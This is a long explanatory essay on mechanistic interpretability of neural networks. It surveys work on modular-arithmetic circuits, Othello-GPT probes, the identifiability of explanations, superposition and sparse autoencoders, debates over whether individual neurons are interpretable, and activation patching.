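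In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons that share a frequency as a single group, in hundreds of newly trained networks and in two that Zhong and colleagues had published. The activations of the supposed Clock network formed the same disc as those of the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Later work gives more support to the circle itself. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that adds numbers shown as images.

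The argument from underdetermination still holds without this example. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained did move from memorised answers to a general procedure, whatever the best name for that procedure is. Whether two networks use "the same" procedure also depends on how much detail one includes. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. Supporters of the mechanistic view should worry more that careful researchers, with complete access to the same tiny networks, disagreed about how those networks add. Also, only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

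### Reverse engineering a program nobody wrote

In June 2022 Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared this kind of research to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A compiled program, or binary, is a long string of machine instructions without the variable names and comments that made the original readable. The parts correspond as follows:

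| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs the binary | Network architecture |
| Program state, held in memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

Olah argues that a network has far too many possible inputs to examine one by one. Ordinary programs do too, but engineers can still understand them because the code is a finite description of what the program does with any input. The weights are also a finite description. But a line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y are, and a weight likewise only describes how some activations affect others. Olah therefore considers finding the variables to be the central task. In a network, these variables are features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name. In the network that adds modulo 113, they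 were sines and cosines at five frequencies, and most of the weights made sense once Nanda and colleagues identified them.

The comparison assumes that activations can be divided into parts that make sense separately. Olah acknowledges this and calls it essential to the whole project. The assumption is empirical, and neurons that respond to several unrelated things are already a problem for it. The comparison is also too encouraging. A binary usually comes from source code that a person wrote, so an understandable version once existed, but training produces the weights directly, and there may never have been an understandable version to recover. Olah does expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and warns against hoping for short answers.

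### Representation or lookup

Yetman asks whether a language model has anything like variables or only retrieves what it has memorised, and treats this as a question about which kind of algorithm the model runs, separate from whether it understands anything. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature of the world or of the input if the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it makes possible behaviour that holds up when conditions change a little, and the state is part of the mechanism that causes the behaviour. A street map of Toronto represents the streets for someone who navigates by it. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the traveller's behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

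Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on millions of move lists from the board game Othello, without any rules or pictures of the board. It chose a legal move 99.99% of the time when asked to continue a game. When they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games and tested it on ordinary games, it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. It's hard to see how a table of memorised games could do that.

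Yetman nevertheless denies that any behaviour can prove that a system has representations. Suppose a driver called Maha has to collect the children from school on the way home, by a route she has never driven, and she arrives home with them. We can't tell from her arrival whether she used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to work in her town.

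For Othello-GPT, the evidence that Yetman wants came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. A second group of researchers used one to read whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed the activations to flip a piece from one side to the other, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. They also found that late in a game the model often computes its next move before it computes the board state, most likely because almost every empty square is legal by then. That would be very hard to learn from the moves alone.

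This is strong evidence against pure lookup in Othello-GPT, which was trained only on one board game. Researchers have since made similar interventions on much larger models. Yetman concludes only that language models don't always look things up, and allows that they sometimes do. There are also many possibilities between the two options. A model could rely on many rules like Maha's, each reliable within a limited range of cases, and Yetman concedes that whether such rules are robust enough to count depends on the task and the conditions.

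### Explanations that people can understand

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a mechanistic explanation by four conditions. It must explain the network itself, not the larger program that samples tokens or calls tools. It must refer to things that are really there, not to convenient fictions. It must trace the causes from input to output without gaps, and it must be falsifiable. Explaining GPT-4's errors by the task it was trained for, as McCoy and colleagues did, does not fit this definition. It is closer to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a telic explanation, like saying that the heart is for pumping blood. It may still be a good explanation of why training produced a model with those weaknesses.

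They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A table of all 12,769 answers would be behaviourally faithful to the finished network that adds modulo 113, but not explanatorily faithful, because it has no step that corresponds to the sines and cosines.

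An explanation could meet all these conditions and still be incomprehensible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore identify an assumption the field depends on, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good enough explanations and tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The opposite possibility is that models rely on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but can't be translated into human terms. For now the principle is more of a hope than a hypothesis, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi neither argue that it is true nor define the class of systems it covers.

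Modular multiplication gives some reason for the hope. Networks learn this task too, but earlier analyses found a mess of frequencies, which suggested a less understandable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from analysing the network with the wrong mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms, an ordinary piece of number theory that researchers had not thought to look for. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents to get 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7, as does 12. But arithmetic is a favourable case, because mathematicians had worked out the relevant concepts long ago, and no comparable theory exists for a task like writing a tactful letter.

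If even the weak principle is false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers who work on internals should consider doing something else. This would seriously weaken the mechanistic view, because nobody could grasp the explanations it requires. It would not vindicate the statistical view, because several procedures could still produce the same outputs, and people would be unable to tell which one a model uses. The instrumental view would be least affected, since a probe that warns of a bad output is useful even if no one understands the computation behind it.

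### When several explanations fit the same activations

There is an obvious way to turn the argument around. If many procedures fit the same outputs, perhaps many also fit the same activations, and then looking inside only moves the problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check the possible explanations systematically. They borrow a term from statistics and ask whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one of them meets the standards researchers use. (This is a different problem from false positives, where a method finds a pattern that the model doesn't use.)

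One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Researchers would like to know which way the network uses, and where in the network the computation happens.

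Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR without the rest, and then for logic gates that could describe each neuron in the circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the researchers swapped in activations from other inputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

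The median number of explanations under the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. None of the networks had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for research on language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so an explanation has very little behaviour to account for. When they trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Some of the variety may also be harmless. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many circuits can implement the same algorithm, and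 someone who only wants to know the algorithm may not care which circuit the network uses. But Méloux and colleagues found different algorithms as well as different locations. They accept that large models may not have the problem, but say that someone would have to show why it goes away.

They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, and testing each explanation in several independent ways. The objection also has a logical limit, because internal evidence can rule out some explanations even when it leaves more than one. Many procedures that fit a model's outputs do not fit its activations. Othello-GPT's legal moves in unfamiliar games had already made it implausible that the model was looking moves up, but they did not show what it did instead. Editing the model's internal representation of the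 board gave evidence that its moves depended on that representation.

The other reply Méloux and colleagues discuss is to stop asking for a single true explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Researchers could likewise accept any account of a model that lets them predict and control what it does. This policy is sensible, but adopting it means giving up the mechanistic view for the instrumental one.

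## The analogy with reading a compressed file without decompressing it

Sceptics of research on model internals sometimes compare activations to the bytes of a compressed file. A zip file opened in a text editor looks like gibberish, and a reader has to unpack it to find out what it contains. On this analogy, the activations in the middle of a forward pass determine the output but mean nothing until the model has produced it, so one might as well read the output. The comparison circulates informally. If it were right, it would be a more serious objection than the problem of several explanations fitting the same activations, because the activations would contain nothing to interpret.

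### Prediction as compression

The analogy starts from something true, which is that a good predictor of text is also a good compressor of text. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same language model. The sender can save space by using short codes for tokens the model expects and long codes for tokens it doesn't. In information theory, the ideal cost of a token to which the model gives probability p is

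cost in bits = −log₂ p

A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits.

Arithmetic coding gets very close to this ideal. It divides the line from 0 to 1 so that each candidate token gets a stretch as long as its probability. With the invented probabilities for "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets the stretch from 0 to 0.67, "located" gets 0.67 to 0.91, and "a" gets the rest. The sender takes the stretch for the actual token, divides it in the same way among the candidates for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. Any number inside the final stretch identifies the whole text to a receiver who runs the same model. Each halving of the stretch adds about one binary digit to that number, so "Paris" takes about 0.6 bits and "a" about 3.5.

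These are the training errors from the same example, 0.41 and 2.41, converted to bits by dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Pretraining therefore reduces the number of bits needed to send the training text.

In this scheme, the weights are part of the program that compresses and decompresses the text, not the compressed file, which is the number that the sender transmits. Programmers routinely read the code of such programs, so the equivalence of prediction and compression gives no reason to think that weights or activations are unreadable.

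### Why part of a zip file is unreadable

Zip files usually save space by replacing repeated text with an instruction to copy it from earlier in the file. Take the string "Paris in spring, Paris in summer". The second "Paris in s" begins 17 characters after the first and is 10 characters long, so a compressor can store

Paris in spring, [go back 17, copy 10]ummer

In the file "Bread and honey, [go back 17, copy 10]jam", the instruction in brackets stands for "Bread and ", but someone who finds only the instruction can't tell that. Zip files also give common symbols shorter bit patterns than rare ones, so a reader who starts in the middle may not know where one symbol ends and the next begins.

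The analogy holds only if activations are like that instruction. People who use it tend to treat three separate claims as one: that the weights are an archive of the training text, that an activation is a compressed form of the output, and that explaining something means describing it briefly.

### The weights as an archive

A model's weights are far too small to be a full archive of its training text. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is less than a hundredth of a bit per token. The weights may store some passages word for word, but they can't store most of the text that way.

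*I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin's companion piece to a Princeton paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, compares a language model to a JPEG. JPEG compression is lossy. It might shrink a photo from 25 megabytes to 3 by permanently discarding variations in colour that people hardly notice, whereas zip compression is lossless, so one can recover the original exactly. In pretraining, information is worth keeping if it helps the model predict the next token, and the rest can be discarded. Later training on human preferences changes which information is worth keeping.

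Conklin uses a theory called the information bottleneck to make this precise. If X is the input, Y the thing to be predicted and Z the model's internal representation of the input, a good Z makes the following as large as possible:

I(Z; Y) − β × I(X; Z)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another, and β sets how heavily to penalise detail. Suppose there are four equally likely prompts, which ask for the capital of France or Italy in one of two wordings, so the right answer is "Paris" or "Rome".

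| What the representation keeps | Bits about the prompt | Bits about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country and wording | 2 | 1 |
| Country only | 1 | 1 |
| Wording only | 1 | 0 |

Keeping only the country is best because it discards a bit of information that doesn't help with the answer. *Learning is Forgetting*, an ICLR paper, examines how close real models come to the best possible trade-off. Conklin says the paper is the first to show quantitatively that pretraining is lossy compression.

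If Conklin is right, compression is a reason to expect a language model's activations to be interpretable. A lossless format doesn't have to store similar things in similar ways, so two slightly different recordings of a song might share almost no bits. Lossy compression for a purpose places things close together when they serve that purpose equally well. In the example, both prompts about France would have the same representation, and a researcher could compare the prompts to discover what they have in common.

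Conklin is more cautious, arguing that large distributed systems are hard to understand from their parts alone. The paper contrasts research on individual heads, layers or subspaces with an account of the whole model. Such an account may explain why one model generalises better than another, but it is less suited to explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

### Activations during a run

Unlike a compressed file, a model's activations take up much more space than the data they are computed from. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, specifying one token takes 17 bits, so our five-token prompt takes 85 bits. In a model with 30 layers, the prompt produces 600,000 residual-stream activations, which take up 9.6 million bits at 16 bits each. They contain no more information about the prompt than the original 85 bits, because the model computes them from the prompt.

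A model's activations differ from a zip file in that the output doesn't exist yet. A better comparison is a calculation on paper. To multiply 347 by 28, someone might write down 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, then add them to get 9,716. Anyone who looked at the paper before the final addition could read the partial results and, if the total turned out wrong, use them to find the mistake. Whether a model's activations contain anything as clear as "6,940" is an empirical question, and comparing them to a zip file takes the answer for granted.

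Sceptics could reply that the paper is legible because a person wrote it for people to read. That's fair, and it is why researchers intervene on activations as well as look at them. When Niwa and colleagues copied a vector from one run into another, the later layers continued from the altered state and gave a higher score to the answer for the copied year. A stored file has no run to interrupt, and editing its bytes so that the instruction above becomes "go back 16" just makes it decompress to "Paris in spring, aris in spummer".

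The closest thing to an activation in the analogy is the working memory of the program that unpacks the file. For an ordinary zip file, that memory holds the most recently unpacked text in plain form, because the program copies from it to produce later text. An engineer who paused the program could read that text.

### Codes that can be read in part

Some codes let a reader decode one part without decoding the whole. The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* proposes that this property is part of what people mean by understanding, since someone who understands a system can answer a question about one aspect of it without going through everything they know.

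A locally decodable code lets a reader recover any one bit of a message from a few bits of the coded version, even if some of it is damaged. A classic example, the Hadamard code, stores a parity for every possible set of positions in the message, which is 1 if the set contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Suppose the message is 101 and the reader wants the first bit. The reader chooses any set of the other positions, such as the second and third, and looks up its parity, which is 1 because they contain 0 and 1. The reader then looks up the parity of all three positions, which is 0. Adding the first position changed the parity, so the first bit must be 1. If some stored bits might be wrong, the reader can repeat this with other sets and take the majority answer.

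Each answer takes only two lookups, but the code is enormous. A 3-bit message becomes 8 bits, and a 30-bit message becomes more than a billion. According to the post, any code that needs only two lookups must grow exponentially with the message. The post suggests there may be a similar conflict between brevity and accessibility in understanding generally. I wouldn't give that much weight for language models, because much of the code's length protects the message against damage, and an explanation of a model doesn't need that protection.

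Without that protection, making part of a compressed file readable takes little extra space. A compressor could write out "Paris in summer" in full, which adds a few characters and makes the second half of the string readable on its own. A compressed file can therefore be readable in parts if its format allows it.

### Short descriptions that explain nothing

The same post discusses a question from a user called jake_mendel, who asks why a zip file of a model's weights doesn't count as understanding if understanding is compression. Zipping the weights probably compresses them more than any current research on internals could, yet nobody would learn anything about the model from the zip file.

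One commenter guesses that most of the saving comes from the number format, because weights roughly follow a bell curve and the standard way of storing numbers is inefficient for values distributed like that. The commenter suggests zipping a trained model's weights and, separately, random numbers from a bell curve to see whether both shrink by the same amount. If they did, the saving would not come from anything that training put in the weights.

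Another commenter gives an example of a description that is both shorter and more informative. Zip would treat the matrix with rows (0.588, −0.809) and (0.809, 0.588) as four numbers, but it can be described as a rotation by 54 degrees. (The comment mistakenly says 36 degrees.) This description also makes clear what the matrix does to any vector, which is not obvious from its entries.

The amount of computation needed to get from a description to the behaviour also matters. A third commenter observes that the training data, architecture and training algorithm together specify a model, but that deriving its behaviour from them takes a great deal of computation. The analogy can therefore be used against the statistical view. An explanation that consists of the training text and objective resembles a compressed file, and unpacking it means training the model. McCoy and colleagues avoided that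 computation by directly testing one consequence of the objective, that probable answers are easier.

### Superposition

In a better version of the sceptics' analogy, activations are readable in principle but the model stores them in a tangled code. The main reason to think so is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used small networks to explain how superposition could make a single neuron respond to many unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity.

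A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

You can store some features by adding up their directions. To read one back, you take the dot product of the sum with its direction (multiply matching entries and add), then set negative values to zero.

| Features present | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
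|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the reading is perfect. With two, the right features can still be identified, but at half strength, and with all three, the features cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at a time, which is plausible for language, since most passages have nothing to do with most topics. It also works far better in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, compared with −0.5 between any two of the three directions in the plane.

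The analogy is right about individual numbers in such a code. If the first entry of the stored vector is −0.5, that could mean B or C. But a reader who has the list of directions can tell which from the second entry, without running the rest of the model.

Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. If two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as dimensions. A neuron that responds to several features therefore doesn't prove that the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

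### Sparse autoencoders

To find the directions, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used the method to look for features in language models' activations. It takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each feature i in a large dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction along which the autoencoder looks for the feature, and cᵢ is an adjustable threshold. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ, plus a constant vector b:

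x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, gives formulas of the same form for transcoders, a variant that learns to reproduce what a component of the model outputs from what it takes in. In the standard version, training adjusts all the directions and thresholds to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (The directions dᵢ have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.)

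The three directions in the plane show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild the vector (1, 0) exactly. The penalty is λ for the first set and 4λ for the second, so training favours the explanation with one feature. However, with λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the strength of A is 0.95 rather than 1, so the penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate a feature it has identified correctly.

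The rebuilt activations lose more than this. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder's reconstruction into a model's residual stream usually made the model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Those autoencoders are now old, but the estimate shows how much of a model a list of readable features could miss. The features also may not belong to the model at all. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, replaces the list of features with a description in words.

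### The case that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to establish the view that neural networks are tangled inside, argued that this view was mostly a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's long essay from the AI company Goodfire, starts with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in its last layer made sense. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car feature there for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. Cammarata also traces the famous neuron's responses to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a Newsroom America report on the essay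 (October 2026).

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also compared versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, which is a good test because superposition should get worse when a network has less capacity. The smaller networks had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated ones.

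For language models, Cammarata's evidence is less complete. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, counted each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated jobs come from a neuron's growth during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

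Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation you include. For example, you would count two jobs for a neuron that responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" unless you knew its history, in which case you would count one.

In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this more carefully in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in such a model consists of many small networks ("experts"), and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what makes each neuron fire and what its output affects, and found that most neurons have a single role or one role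 that matters far more than the others.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description as vague as "American places" would often be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values that a model guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Using the descriptions, the agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were merely plausible.

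Goodfire is not alone in this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that accounting for a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the usual objections to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens to list the words it promotes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and it adds "John" in both cases. Without knowing what the neuron adds, this can look like an arbitrary mixture.

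In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found neurons useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steered models about as well as trained methods.

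### Objections to the neuron results

Newsroom America also reported sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did not think the work changed the overall picture much. All three were responding before Goodfire published its technical paper, and more specific objections followed.

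*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, it found how many neurons one must keep per token to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose, because the larger models have so many more neurons. The same happened in every family of "dense" models, which have no experts.

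| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's choice of model also helped its result. Tigges and colleagues did not count one expert that is always active. According to inneratom-ai, including it raises the share of neurons that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually easy to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in these models are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. Cammarata reports similar results for both kinds of model, but nobody outside Goodfire has yet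 tested the 90% figure, though inneratom-ai plans to.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that everything depends on which texts the researchers used. People want to look inside models partly to anticipate strange behaviour, so descriptions of neurons ought to work on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model meets for the first time in the prompt. The post proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation is more informative than just reading the prompt. A description that works on ordinary web text may not meet it.

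Readable neurons would not make the whole network readable either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to use superposition in the residual stream but not in feed-forward neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. That would reconcile much of the new evidence with the older theory, but the connections between components would still be hard to read from the weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that components communicate through the crowded residual stream, so the weights can imply a strong connection between two components that never interact on real text. A researcher who knew exactly what each component stands for would still find connections in the weights that do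 nothing useful.

Neurons may not be the best units. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* argues that a good unit should describe the activations accurately and remain clear when the text changes, and that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both requirements. Still, the neuron results seriously weaken the claim that a model's internal code is unreadable without a special decoder. There is now good evidence that individual neurons have describable roles, but much weaker evidence that a person could understand a large model by collecting those descriptions.

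### Whether a short description exists

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that a very large model may have no description short enough for a person to grasp. This differs from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's worry about alien concepts, because a model could have too many concepts for a person to grasp even if each one were familiar.

Information theory gives the argument some support. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ strings at least ten bits shorter that could describe them, so fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by that much. However, trained weights are not random strings, and the counting argument doesn't show how much structure they have. The number of neurons is more relevant. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million feed-forward neurons, so describing each in ten words would take about 13 million words, more than anyone could hold in mind, and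 would still leave out how the neurons interact. Leading models are probably much larger.

The best reply is that an explanation answers a particular question, and most questions concern only part of the model. Someone who wants to know why a model named Juventus as Ronaldo's club doesn't need to know how it writes rhymes. They need a description they can consult in parts, like a locally decodable code. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* suggests one such use, comparing a model before and after further training to see what changed, much as programmers compare two versions of a file. A description can also leave out detail. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely towards immediate safety work and research at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives the needs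 of safety work as the main reason, not a belief that full decomposition is impossible.

This reply works less well for questions about everything a model might do. To explain one bad answer, a researcher may need to understand only the few parts of the model that produced it. But a partial description can't show that no prompt will ever lead to such an answer, because that requires ruling out every other part as a cause.

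## Whether a reading of activations is about the model

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in a model's activations that tracks whether a film review is positive. The model may use the pattern when it writes about the review. But the pattern may only reflect the input, since a word like "awful" affects the activations whether or not the model uses that information. Or the researcher's method may be so flexible that it would find such a pattern almost anywhere.

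Much of what researchers know about telling these cases apart comes from Othello-GPT, the small network that learned to continue lists of Othello moves. A simple program can work out the true board after any list of moves, so researchers can check their findings against it.

### Reading the board with a probe

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the state of the board, which is never included in Othello-GPT's input.

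Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether the network nevertheless keeps track of the board. For each square they trained a probe, which computes

probabilities = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation vector at the latest move, a list of 512 numbers, and W is a matrix with one row each for black, white and empty. Each row gives a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and softmax turns the three sums into probabilities. Training adjusts W and leaves the network alone. Because this probe can only take weighted sums, researchers call it linear. Li and colleagues also tried a more powerful probe with two layers:

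probabilities = softmax(W₁ max(0, W₂x))

They trained both kinds of probe on three versions of the network. The error rates below are for positions the probes were not trained on, at whichever layer gave the lowest error.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

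A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The probe on the random network is wrong only 25.4% of the time, because the activations of an untrained network still carry some information about which squares the players have used. The evidence for what the model learned in training is therefore the drop from 25.4% to the trained network's 1.7%.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from activations that merely recorded the moves. That is less likely here, because the same probe did badly on the random network. But the trained network might still compute the board as a by-product and produce its moves without using it.

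A probe's failure can also mislead. Li and colleagues concluded from the poor linear results that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent, and a linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to as much as 99.6% (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

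The labels matter because a linear probe can add numbers but not multiply them. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black. A linear probe therefore can't recover the colour, even if it can read both numbers. The apparent finding about the network resulted from the researchers' choice of labels.

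### Copying an activation from one run to another

The usual way to test whether an output depends on an activation is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe in three steps:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and note the output.
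3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

In each run the researcher takes the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of the patch is

(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75, so copying this one activation restored three quarters of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. An effect of 0 would mean the copy changed nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean result. A negative effect would mean the copy pushed the answer further towards "Rome".

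The size of the effect depends on the measure used. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only candidates, the same three runs would give "Paris" probabilities of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88, and the effect measured by probability would be about 0.90. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere, so score differences are usually better.

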